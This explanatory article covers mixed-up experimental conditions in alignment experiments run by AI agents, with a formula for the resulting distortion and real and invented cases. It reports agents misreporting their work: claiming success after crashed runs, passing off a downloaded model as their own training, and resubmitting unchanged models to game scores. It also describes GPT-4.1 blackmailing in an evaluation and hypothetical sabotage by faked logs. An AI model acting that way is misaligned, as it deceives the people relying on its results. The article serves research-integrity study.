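# Detecting mixed-up experimental conditions when AI agents run alignment experiments

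## Alignment experiments and the AI agents that run them

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of its evidence comes from experiments on language models. A researcher puts a model, or several versions of it, into different situations and counts how often it lies, flatters the user or breaks a rule. Each setting being compared is called a condition. The simplest design has a treatment condition, which includes the change being studied, and a control condition, which does not. The finding is the difference between their scores.

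AI agents now do part of this work. A research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs experiments through tools, with little human input at each step. The code it writes can contain a silent error, a fault that gives a wrong result without a crash, a warning or obviously odd output. A condition-mixing error is a silent error in which results labeled as one condition come wholly or partly from another, so the measured difference between the conditions is wrong.

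### What an experiment compares

Take an invented example. An agent has the task of finding out whether fine-tuning makes a model deceptive. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples; the model before it is the base model, and the model after it is the tuned model. The agent tests both under two system prompts, a system prompt being the text that precedes the user's message and sets the model's role and rules. The neutral prompt simply asks for answers. The pressure prompt gives the model a reason to lie, such as a sales target that an honest answer would miss. Two models crossed with two prompts make four conditions, and the agent puts the same 500 questions to each. Because the example is invented, the true rates of deceptive answers are known:

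| | Neutral prompt | Pressure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% (25 of 500) | 10% (50 of 500) |
| Tuned model | 10% (50 of 500) | 40% (200 of 500) |

The base model's rates are the baseline against which the agent judges the tuned model. Fine-tuning adds 5 percentage points of deception under the neutral prompt and 30 under the pressure prompt. A researcher would probably care most about the 25-point difference between those effects, because it means that fine-tuning has made the model far more sensitive to pressure. In a real run, the measured rates would usually differ slightly from the true rates. With 500 questions and a true rate of 10%, the measured rate would be between about 7% and 13% in 95% of runs.

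### From settings file to sentence

The 40% in the table is the result of several steps, starting with a settings file that lists the model, the adapter, the system prompt, the questions and where to save the results. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that stores what fine-tuning changed. The program loads it on top of the base model, so "base" and "tuned" may use the same large model file and differ only in whether the adapter is loaded.

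The program then joins the pressure prompt to the first question and sends both to the model. It writes the model's answer to an output file with the question's number and, usually, a label such as "tuned-pressure". After 500 such calls, an automated scorer, which is a program or another language model, reads the file and marks each deceptive answer 1 and each honest answer 0. An analysis script gathers the rows that share the label, divides the 200 deceptive answers by the total of 500, and puts 40% in a table. Finally, the agent writes that fine-tuning raised deception under pressure from 10% to 40%.

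The weights and prompt that the program used for a call determine the true condition of the answer. After the call, only the name of a folder, column or variable records that condition. The answer is plain text, and a lie from the base model reads much like a lie from the tuned one. The agent's closing sentence uses two cells of the table, so the names must be correct at every step from the call to the table for both cells. For the 25-point figure, they must be correct for all four.

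### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most extensive trials of agents that run alignment experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. On August 28, 2026, Anthropic announced a broader study in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*. The later version of the underlying paper is Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

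The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to find training methods that reduce a known fault in a small open model. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, proposed a method, and wrote it up as a short paper before there were any results. A second model, the monitor, checked the code for banned shortcuts such as using benchmark data. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted the weights to a separate evaluator, which returned the scores. The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours or until the scores leveled off.

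Chen and colleagues express success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, which they call headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.60 on an honesty benchmark and the trained model scores 0.90, the method has closed 0.30 of the 0.40 gap to a perfect score, or 75%. The agents maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline gets zero. The baseline appears twice in the formula, so every percentage depends on that score having come from the untrained model.

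The first version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each of the ten faults:

| Alignment failure | Behaviour at issue | Target model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
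| Hallucination | Making claims that a provided source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful action for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Disclosing or using someone's private details in the wrong setting | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
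| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the real goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |

The leading method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up under Petri, an automated audit in which one model converses with another to try to draw out the bad behaviour. However, all ten methods lowered scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's safeguard against lost capability allows drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

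For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. The paper acknowledges that the comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

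In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

These results come from problems that already had a score to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studies agents that create benchmarks, found that humans still play a pivotal part in that work, especially in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because choosing what to measure is a different task from improving a score on an existing measure.

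The deception work resembles the invented example. In its write-up for the winning method, the agent describes a model that names Australia's capital correctly when asked plainly, but not when the user offers a $200 tip for a pleasing answer. The method trains an adapter on pressured and neutral versions of the same questions. It also uses matched pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The training data and the final test therefore both contain conditions that a program can mix up.

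Chen and colleagues looked for misconduct and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. That figure doesn't measure how often agents mix up conditions by mistake. The separate evaluator reduces the opportunities for such mistakes because the agent never labels or scores its own test results, but the agent could still submit weights from the wrong training run.

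### Smaller projects, where agents hold the whole chain

Few projects have an evaluator of that kind. Florian Dietz described an idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which then designed, ran and evaluated the experiment and wrote most of the resulting article, *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty*. The experiment tests whether a model is more likely to notice a bad instruction planted in its input if a paragraph in the system prompt warns that its inputs may have been altered to test it. The bad instruction is disguised as a note from an earlier session and says, for example, that recommendations should favour the company's own products.

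Each element is either present or absent, giving four conditions in the same two-by-two design as the invented example. Claude Code ran 50 advisory tasks in each condition on two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, for 400 runs in total. Before answering, the model listed its three most likely biases, and other Claude agents scored whether it had identified the planted note in its list.

With the note present, the warning raised detection from 90% to 100% for Claude and from 52% to 82% for GPT-4o. It also reduced how often GPT-4o obeyed the note, from 30% of runs to 6%. Claude never obeyed it. This evidence is preliminary because the scoring agents knew the hypothesis and were all Claude models.

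The article ends by calling the effect "much larger for Claude", although its headline figures are a gain of 10 points for Claude and 30 for GPT-4o. A stricter count, which requires the model to identify the note as planted, shows a larger effect for Claude, 28 points to 10. The closing claim may be based on that count, but the sentence does not mention it. The problem is in how the article reports the result, though the conditions behind the table may be sound.

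Louis Thomson's *Prism* automates more of the process, using four agents to study safety evaluations by altering them. An Orchestrator forms hypotheses, an Explorer finds the passage of the evaluation to change, an Executor runs the variants, and an Analyst compares the model's behaviour across them. Thomson ran it on Agentic Misalignment, an evaluation in which a model reads a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The evaluation counts how often the model resorts to blackmail. After one opening request, Prism completed nine rounds of experiments without human input, at a cost of about $110 in model calls plus a subscription.

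One round tested whether GPT-4.1 blackmails because its instructions praise working independently. The control kept the original instructions, the treatment deleted the lines with that praise, and a placebo replaced them with neutral lines of similar length. Each condition had 40 runs. To keep the Analyst impartial, the Orchestrator renamed the placebo A, the treatment B and the control C, and restored the names afterwards. Blinding is good practice, but it adds a step where two labels could be swapped.

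The model used the affair as leverage in 85% of control runs, 88% of treatment runs and 90% of placebo runs, so the deleted lines made no detectable difference. In a later round, Prism deleted more of the instructions, and the evaluation's own blackmail score fell from 78% to 26%. The Analyst found that the share of runs with any use of leverage fell only from 96% to 90%. GPT-4.1 had largely switched to urging colleagues to apply the pressure. The conditions were as intended, but the built-in scorer missed these cases because it counts only threats sent to the executive.

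### Why a clean exit and a plausible number are not enough

A program exits cleanly when it reaches its end without an error that stops it. This shows that the computer could carry out every instruction, but not that the instructions matched the experiment's plan. A program can exit cleanly after loading the base model where the plan calls for the tuned one, or after reading yesterday's output file instead of today's.

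Checking whether a result is plausible does little to catch mixed-up conditions, because people run experiments when they do not know the answer. Suppose the adapter in the invented example fails to load for the tuned-pressure condition. The agent measures about 10% when the true figure is 40%, and reports that fine-tuning does not harm honesty under pressure. The 10% figure looks plausible, and many readers would welcome the finding.

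Swapped labels would be just as hard to detect in real results. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system to see what each contributed to the work on sycophancy. Headroom closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the forum where agents share results, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature survey. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two baselines differ by about as much as the forum appears to contribute. If someone swapped two of the four labels, a reader could not tell from the numbers.

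Prism's null result on the independence lines was open to the same doubt. The Explorer had warned beforehand that Python's text-replacement command returns the original text, with no error, when it cannot find the passage to replace. A dash of the wrong length in the search text would have made the treatment identical to the control. The Executor's log shows 120 completed runs with no errors or retries, but it would have shown the same after a failed replacement. Two identical conditions might also have produced rates of 85% and 88%. The Analyst's notes on the files show that the replacement did work in the system prompt, which had 1,788 characters in the control and 1,678 in the treatment. The difference of 110 characters is the length of the deleted sentence and one space.

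## What counts as mixing up experimental conditions

A failed text replacement in Prism would have left no real difference between the conditions to measure. Other condition-mixing errors shrink a real difference, or reverse it so that a harmful change looks helpful. These errors can occur at different points between the settings file and the sentence that reports the result, and a check at one point can miss an error at another. A full description of an error therefore states both how it affected the measured difference and where it occurred.

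### Merge, swap and partial mixing

In a merge, two labels refer to the same condition, so any measured difference between them is due to chance. If the adapter in the invented example never loads, the base model produces both the "base" and the "tuned" answers.

A swap exchanges the labels of two conditions. For example, the file named "tuned" holds the base model's answers and the file named "base" holds the tuned model's. The measured difference between the models keeps its size but changes its sign.

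In partial mixing, only some of the results are under the wrong label. An agent could cause this by resuming an interrupted run and appending the last 100 answers to the wrong file.

One formula covers all three. Let T be the true rate of deceptive answers in the treatment condition and C the true rate in the control. Suppose that a share *a* of the results labeled "treatment" really come from the control, and a share *b* of the results labeled "control" really come from the treatment. If the misfiled results are typical of the condition that produced them, the measured rates are:

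measured treatment rate = (1 − a)T + aC

measured control rate = (1 − b)C + bT

Subtracting the control rate from the treatment rate leaves T multiplied by (1 − a − b), minus C multiplied by the same factor:

measured difference = (1 − a − b) × (T − C)

Under the pressure prompt, T is 40% and C is 10%, so the true difference is 30 points. The formula gives these results:

| What happened | a | b | Rate labeled "tuned" | Rate labeled "base" | Measured difference |
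|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 0 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 100 base results filed as tuned | 1/6 | 0 | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
| 100 results exchanged each way | 1/5 | 1/5 | 34% | 16% | 18 points |
| Adapter missing from the tuned model | 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Full swap | 1 | 1 | 10% | 40% | −30 points |

When 100 base results end up in the tuned file, 100 of its 600 results come from the wrong condition, so *a* is one-sixth. The base file is left with 400 results, all of them base results.

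The effect on the difference depends only on the sum of *a* and *b*. If the sum is below 1, the error shrinks the difference. If it is exactly 1, the difference disappears, and if it is above 1, the difference changes sign. The difference can disappear even when both models ran correctly. For example, a script that shuffled all 1,000 answers and split them into two files of 500 would produce a rate of about 25% in each.

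Significance tests don't detect partial mixing. After 100 results are exchanged each way, the remaining 18-point difference is nearly seven standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the measurement). The result is clearly significant, but the true effect is two-thirds larger. The same mistake can hide a small effect altogether. Under the neutral prompt, fine-tuning raises deception from 5% to 10%, a difference of about three standard errors. Exchanging 100 results each way changes these rates to 6% and 9%, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors, and the agent would report no significant effect.

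The formula fails when misfiling depends on the outcome, and partial mixing can then exaggerate an effect. For example, a program might retry calls after a timeout and always write the retried answers to the tuned file. Long answers time out more often, and deceptive answers may be longer than honest ones. In the extreme case, all 50 of the base model's deceptive answers move to the tuned file and none of its honest ones do. The tuned file then has 250 deceptive answers out of 550, or 45%, and the base file has none. The measured difference is 45 points, whereas the formula would give 27.

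In designs with more than two conditions, swapped labels can also distort an interaction, which is a difference between two differences. In this example, fine-tuning raises deception by 30 points with the pressure prompt and 5 points without it, so the interaction is 25 points. If a script swaps the base and tuned labels under the pressure prompt only, the measured effects become −30 and 5, and the interaction becomes −35. The agent would then report that fine-tuning makes the model slightly more deceptive in ordinary use and much more honest under pressure. If fine-tuning instead added 30 points under both prompts, the true interaction would be zero, but swapping the labels under one prompt would create an apparent interaction of 60 points.

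### Running, labeling and reporting

A program can run a different model or prompt than the plan calls for. It can also run the right ones but attach the wrong label to the results. Or the run and the label can both be right, but the author puts the result in the wrong place in the report.

Leaving out an adapter is an easy way to run the wrong thing. Many researchers run open models with vLLM, a program that loads a base model once and keeps any number of adapters beside it. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the manual page for the most common type of adapter, shows that the user chooses an adapter separately for each request. In Python, a call to the tuned model and a call to the base model differ by one argument:

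    llm.generate(prompts, settings, lora_request=tuned)
    llm.generate(prompts, settings)

Both calls are valid, and the one without the adapter returns ordinary answers from the base model. When vLLM runs as a server, the "model" field determines which is used, by naming either the adapter or the base model. If the agent's script puts the base model's name there and saves the answers as "tuned-pressure", the server completes all 500 requests normally. vLLM returns an error when it cannot find or load an adapter, but here the script didn't request one. The result is a merge, with about 10% deception under both labels.

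The same manual page describes two features that could cause subtler mix-ups. For models that accept sound or images, vLLM can apply an adapter automatically whenever a prompt contains that kind of input. But it allows only one adapter per prompt, so a prompt with two kinds of input, each with its own adapter, gets neither. If some prompts in an experiment have sound and others have both sound and images, some of the "tuned" results would then come from the base model. The server can also replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name, which is useful when training continues during an experiment. Answers from before and after the replacement would carry the same correct name but come from different models.

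In a famous case, a neuroscience laboratory gave animals the wrong drug. In 2002 *Science* published the laboratory's finding that MDMA (ecstasy) severely damaged the brain's dopamine system in two species of primates, at doses like those recreational users take. *Retraction of Research Findings* (Ricaurte, Yuan and colleagues, 2003) withdrew the paper because all but one of the animals had received methamphetamine, from a bottle labeled MDMA.

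The group found the error after it failed to repeat its own result. Using a new batch of MDMA, it tried oral doses and then the original dosing method, but neither produced the damage. According to the laboratory's records, the supplier had processed orders for ten grams each of MDMA and methamphetamine on the same day and had sent both bottles in one package. By then the bottle labeled MDMA was empty and gone, but the researchers had the bottle labeled methamphetamine tested, and three independent laboratories found that it contained MDMA. Frozen brains from two of the original animals contained methamphetamine and no MDMA.

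The laboratory knew which bottle each animal's dose had come from, but that identified the drug correctly only if the bottle's label was right. Similarly, an adapter's name in a log identifies the adapter correctly only if the adapter was named correctly. The distortion formula does not apply to this case, because methamphetamine was neither the treatment nor the control. Ricaurte and colleagues had measured a real effect of a drug outside the comparison. The equivalent in the invented example would be to load an adapter from another project and report its behaviour as the tuned model's.

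The clearest example of a labeling error comes from a clinical trial. In November 2018, the leading medical journal *JAMA* published a study of a three-month program that helped patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) manage their illness after a hospital stay. According to a Johns Hopkins Medicine press release, *Study* (2018), patients in the program returned to hospital at half the rate of patients with standard care and had a better quality of life.

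The two groups had been swapped. The corrected paper, *Effect of a Hospital-Initiated Program* (Aboumatar, Naqibuddin and colleagues, 2019), reported that patients in the program had more COPD-related hospital stays and emergency visits, not fewer. Over six months, they averaged 1.40 per patient, compared with 0.72 for usual care (difference 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.15). The program group also had more hospital stays for any cause, 202 compared with 137. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes new research for doctors, had reported that the program was beneficial and later had to tell its readers that it was harmful.

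FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* quotes the journal's explanation. The original data coded the two groups as 1 and 2. A program that prepared the data for analysis converted that one column to 0 and 1 but reversed the groups. Every patient had received the correct care, and every hospital visit was in the data under the right patient.

The main result reversed sign and kept the same size, as the formula predicts for a full swap. The quality-of-life result did not fit this pattern. The original paper reported an improvement, but the corrected analysis found a difference of 5.18 points in favor of usual care, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.11). Swapping the two group labels should not change statistical significance, so the reanalysis probably changed something else as well.

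Clinical trials also provide an example of partial mixing. *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* (Yelland, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming error in REMAP-CAP, a trial that assigns more new patients to whichever treatment is doing better so far. When the program calculated the odds of assigning patients to each treatment, it counted 28 patients in the opposite group from their own, so the trial sent more patients to the worse treatment. Similarly, if a research agent chooses its next experiment from the results of the last one, a few misfiled results could affect what it tests next as well as what it reports.

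Reporting errors are often small and easy to correct. *Error in Figure 2* (2024) corrects a graph from a 2024 trial of a program for war and refugee trauma. The graph's key had swapped the two groups' colors. *Error in Abstract Conclusions and Relevance* (2021) corrects a study of severe complications after childbirth whose abstract had swapped two percentages. The correct figures were 15.7% for women on Medicaid and 14.1% for women with commercial insurance. Neither correction notice mentions any fault in the underlying data. Misattributed numbers, which are real numbers reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run, also arise during reporting.

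Retraction notices give some evidence of how often published research fails at each stage, though the error categories are much broader than condition mixing. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* examined 884 notices and found problems with generating or acquiring data in 42% and problems with preparing or analyzing data in 28%. Examples include laboratory mice of the wrong strain and positive results entered as negative. Someone has to find an error before it can lead to a retraction, so these shares may mostly reflect which errors are easiest to find.

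### Why some checks cannot detect a swap

The analyst on the *JAMA* trial tested the programs, but according to the explanation that FlowingData quotes, the tests never displayed the names of the groups, only the "arm" variable, for example in a regression. Such a regression returns a number comparing patients coded 1 with patients coded 0. The reversed coding changed the sign of that number, but the trial was meant to find out which sign was correct, so the analyst had no reason to reject either.

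This is an instance of a general limit: *a check whose result stays the same when the labels are exchanged cannot detect a swap*. The proof is short. Let X be the results that really come from the treatment and Y the results that really come from the control. A check takes the results labeled "treatment" and the results labeled "control", in that order, and returns a verdict of pass or fail. With correct labels the verdict is V(X, Y), and after a swap it is V(Y, X). By assumption, exchanging the labels never changes the verdict, so

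V(X, Y) = V(Y, X)

The check therefore either passes both versions and misses the swap, or fails both and rejects a correct experiment. More data would not help detect the swap, because the equation holds for data of any size. Combining several such checks would not help either, because each one gives the same result for both versions.

Many common checks give the same result even if the condition labels are swapped. They include checking that each condition has 500 results, confirming that every score is 0 or 1, looking for blank answers, and testing whether the two rates differ significantly in either direction. A human reviewer can't detect a swap either if the only evidence is a table of two rates and there is no reason to expect one to be higher. The *JAMA* trial had 120 patients in each group, so counting patients by group would not have revealed swapped labels. Nor would the number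 of deaths, which was eight in one group and seven in the other.

Yelland and colleagues give an anecdote about an unnamed double-blind trial in which someone swapped the labels on the real product and the control, so every participant got the wrong one. The number and order of the assignments were correct, and nobody noticed the mistake until the trial was over and the researchers were interpreting the results.

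To detect a swap, a check needs a fact that is true of one condition and not the other, such as its size when the groups are unequal. If the plan calls for 500 tuned results and 400 base results, a swap would produce 400 labeled tuned and 500 labeled base. Yelland and colleagues recommend measuring something that the treatment is sure to change. For example, in a trial of iron supplements, the group that took iron should have higher blood levels of ferritin, a protein that stores iron. If the control group has the higher level, the labels are probably reversed. They point out that this would catch a mistake in the analysis code as well as a mistake with the pills.

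The limit applies only to swaps. Checking whether the two output files are identical gives the same result if their labels are swapped, but it can still catch a merge in which a script saved one file twice. It would usually miss the omitted adapter, because language models normally generate text with some randomness, so two runs of the same base model on the same questions produce different text.

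### Confounds, leakage, fabrication and sabotage

Four other problems can look like condition mixing in a table of results, and each has cases near the boundary.

In a **confounded design**, the labels are right, but the conditions differ in something besides the factor under study. For example, if an agent asks the tuned model harder questions than it asks the base model, it can't tell whether the training or the questions caused a difference in the results, and correcting the labels would not help.

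A borderline example is *sdf_can_detangle_em*, a collection of adapters from an alignment study. The study trains a model on synthetic documents that convey a belief, then on risky financial advice, to see whether the belief changes how broadly the model misbehaves afterwards. The collection's notes disclose that the documents differed between conditions in unintended ways, such as the balance between harm that happened and harm that someone averted. This is a confound if the plan was to use these documents as they stood. But if the plan called for documents that differed only in the belief, the training did not match the condition's description, and the case comes closer to running the wrong thing.

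**Train-test leakage** means that a model has seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. The score is attributed to the right model, but it overstates how well that model would do on new questions. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) reports on agents that trained other language models. One agent, Claude Opus 4.6, used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, a test of programming ability.

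Normally this would be only leakage. It would also be condition mixing if the experiment compared models trained with and without test material, because the model labeled "without" would have been trained with it.

**Fabrication.** Condition mixing puts real results under the wrong name, whereas a fabricated number has no run behind it. The two overlap when results from a real run are reported as those of a run that never took place. Clark also reports that a Claude agent downloaded a model that already had instruction training instead of doing the training itself. The model's scores are real, but if the agent presents them as the outcome of its own training, it has fabricated the training and mislabeled the scores. A script that pointed to the downloaded model's folder by mistake would produce the same table.

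**Deliberate sabotage** differs from condition mixing in intent, which the output files may not reveal. An agent that wanted to hide a dangerous result could leave out the adapter and write a false log entry to match, so a record good enough to expose an accident may not expose sabotage.

A deliberate exchange can count as condition mixing rather than sabotage. *Applying the intention-to-treat principle in practice* describes a placebo-controlled trial in which participant 3113 received bottle 3133 by mistake. Weeks later, when a new participant needed bottle 3133, a staff member tried to correct the mistake by giving them bottle 3113. Only one of the bottles held the active drug, so both participants ended up with the wrong treatment. The staff member exchanged the bottles knowingly but was trying to save the trial, so this case belongs with condition mixing.

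Yelland and colleagues cite a case that does not count as a mix-up. In a trial of antibiotics in ambulances, some crews opened sealed envelopes one after another until they found an assignment to antibiotics, and 57% of patients ended up in that group instead of half. The crews interfered on purpose, but the labels were still correct because those patients were in the antibiotics group. The crews introduced a confound by replacing random assignment with their own choice.

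### Disclosed mix-ups in alignment work

Alignment research has no well-known equivalent of the *JAMA* retraction. The closest public evidence is in system cards, in which AI developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's cards include changelogs, and several entries concern mislabeled items.

One day after releasing the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation it had credited to that model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the quotation came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The changelog of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists two corrections from June 2026. Figures in three sections had been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The card had also stated that Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark at maximum effort, when its best result came at high effort.

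The mistakes in the quotation and the setting are reporting errors. The wrong names on the figures probably are too, since the changelog mentions no change to the data. A reader who relied on the uncorrected figures would still have credited one model's results to another.

A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 involves both reporting and leakage. The card originally graphed the model's scores on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles that tests ability rather than alignment. Anthropic replaced these scores with scores on a semi-private set of questions. It had first stated that it trained the model on only the benchmark's public training set, but it then disclosed that training had also included the public test questions. The original graph therefore showed results on questions, at least some of which the model had already seen,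 instead of on unseen ones.

The changelog entry closest to an alignment result is also the least informative. In September 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 corrected its numbers for an evaluation called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. The entry gives no cause, and a typing slip or a faulty scorer could produce wrong numbers as easily as mixed-up conditions could. The correct numbers had already appeared on August 5 in the addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, so for four weeks two of Anthropic's documents gave different results for the same test.

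## How AI agents come to make these errors

One agent-run project disclosed an error similar to partial mixing. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), Claude and GPT agents wrote and ran experiments in a game and a conveyor simulator. At first, a statistic for how often decisions agreed included decisions taken without ammunition, which should have been excluded. The project's checks caught the error.

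Running several experiments at once gives an agent more chances to confuse them. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5 the data, baselines and test scripts from five highly rated papers, withheld each paper's new method, and asked the agent to beat the baselines. It beat them in 1 of 15 runs, and one of its recurring failures was difficulty coordinating parallel experiments. An agent that loses track of which experiment is which can easily file a result under the wrong name, although difficulty coordinating experiments is not itself condition mixing.

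Neither study measures how often agents mix up conditions. Only 21 of the 135 papers that agents wrote for the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026) passed its research-integrity checks, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), but those checks cover far more than mixed-up conditions. The most detailed count of related faults comes from a project that had agents repeat experiments with known results.

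### Baselines that never ran

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, built ABE-Ralph, a system in which Claude reproduces published machine-learning results and a set of checks audits the work. They ran it on 30 well-known methods from 12 fields. Thirteen runs passed every check, and 17 had at least one fault of a kind they call a methodological hallucination: a silent departure from the planned experiment that leaves the program running normally. They sort these faults into five types, and a run can have several:

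| Fault type | What the agent did | Runs (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | Stopped before running all the planned datasets or conditions | 16 |
| Silent protocol degradation | Changed the training or testing procedure without permission | 6 |
| Method integrity collapse | Left out or replaced a core part of the method, or skipped the main comparison | 5 |
| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | Ran the experiment at so small a scale that the ranking of methods reversed | 4 |
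| Quantitative key mismatch | Saved results under a name that the checking program did not expect | 2 |

None of the five types is specifically condition mixing. In a results table, a conclusion inversion looks exactly like a swap because the better method appears worse, but the labels are correct and the error comes from the experiment being too small. The individual cases are more informative than the categories.

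Two of these errors involve baselines that the agent never ran. SimCLR is a method for learning to recognise images without labels, and the paper's central claim is that it beats earlier methods of that kind. The agent queued the baselines, including an untrained network, but didn't run them. It then concluded that SimCLR performed "above chance", a much weaker claim that needs no baseline. DDIM is a faster way of generating images than an older method, DDPM. The agent completed 4 of the 12 planned conditions and never ran DDPM, so it had nothing to measure the speedup against.

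A baseline that never ran leaves an empty cell, which becomes mislabeled if something fills it with another condition's result. Suppose the agent in the invented example never tests the base model under pressure, and its analysis script reads the most recent output file whenever the expected one is missing. The script would put the tuned model's 40% in both cells, merging the two conditions. Yu and colleagues do not report that this happened with SimCLR or DDIM.

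In a third case, the agent did fill the gap. The plan called for testing PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error, on simulated robots. These need continuous control, meaning that a motor can turn by any amount. All nine of those runs crashed, but the agent still reported success at continuous control, based on CartPole, a simple balancing task with only two possible moves. It used a real result from one setting as evidence for another, which is condition mixing at the reporting stage.

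*EXP-Bench* (2025), an earlier test of agents on research experiments, describes agents that reported an improvement from a compression technique without comparing it to the ordinary version.

### Fallbacks and defaults

The case closest to a true merge involves retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up relevant passages before it answers a question. An experiment on RAG needs to separate the effect of the passages from what the model can answer without them. In the ABE-Ralph run, the model answered from its own memory whenever retrieval failed, and the experiment counted those answers as RAG results, combining the conditions with and without retrieval. Answers were exactly correct 42.1% of the time when retrieval worked and 1.8% of the time when it did not.

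Under the distortion formula, if retrieval failed on a quarter of the questions, the rate labeled "RAG" would be 0.75 × 42.1% + 0.25 × 1.8%, or about 32%, and the measured benefit of retrieval would fall from 40 points to 30. If retrieval failed on every question, the measured benefit would be zero. Yu and colleagues do not report how often retrieval failed. Their paper also contains a second, incompatible account of the run, in which the generator failed to compile and the agent replaced it with a text lookup. In that case, the error would be a substituted method rather than merged conditions.

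The same error as with the missing adapter affected a whole model in the run on PEGASUS, a summarisation model whose advantage comes from specialised pretraining. The pretrained weights failed to download, so the agent trained the model from scratch on 50,000 examples and still called it PEGASUS. The resulting model scored 32% below one rival and 55% below another.

Agents write code like this because most programmers want it. Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025), a guide from a cancer research centre, points out that good code in industry usually fails gracefully: a web server should keep serving pages when one part breaks. Coding agents learn that style and fill their programs with default values that absorb errors. In an experiment, a default can silently choose the condition. One line is enough:

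    tuned = load_adapter(path) if path.exists() else None

If the path has a typo, `tuned` is empty, vLLM generates answers with the base model, and the script saves 500 of them as "tuned-pressure". A programmer reviewing this line might well approve it because it handles a missing file.

### What written contracts can catch

ABE-Ralph starts guarding against such faults before the agent writes any code. It turns the original paper into a contract, a structured file that lists the datasets, baselines, essential components, metrics and expected results, along with limits on time and computing power. In the contract for Dense Passage Retrieval, a method for finding passages that answer a question, the baseline is BM25, an older keyword search. The expected result is that the new method finds an answer among the top 20 passages 78% of the time, with 73% to 80% counted as acceptable. The reproduction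 fails if BM25 does as well or better.

The agent then works through eight main steps, which begin with reading the contract and finding authentic data and end with a trial on 5 to 10 examples, the full run and a report. The contract also limits how the agent may respond to problems. If the GPU runs out of memory, for example, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink the images.

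Verification has three levels, and a run must pass all of them. The first compares numbers. Let *m* be the reproduced score of the new method and *b* that of the baseline, and let *m*\* and *b*\* be the published scores. The run passes if

sign(*m* − *b*) = sign(*m*\* − *b*\*) and |*m* − *m*\*| / |*m*\*| ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance set in advance. At the second level, a language model reads the agent's report and judges whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. At the third, a program parses the code and looks for the components that the contract requires.

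The first level would catch a full swap, because the difference would change sign. It would catch only some merges. If the program ran the baseline twice, *m* would probably be too far from the published score. If it ran the new method twice, *m* would be right and the sign of the difference would be random, so the error would go undetected about half the time. The first level also depends on a published result, which a new alignment experiment does not have. The third level would miss an omitted adapter, since a program can contain the code that loads adapters and never use it.

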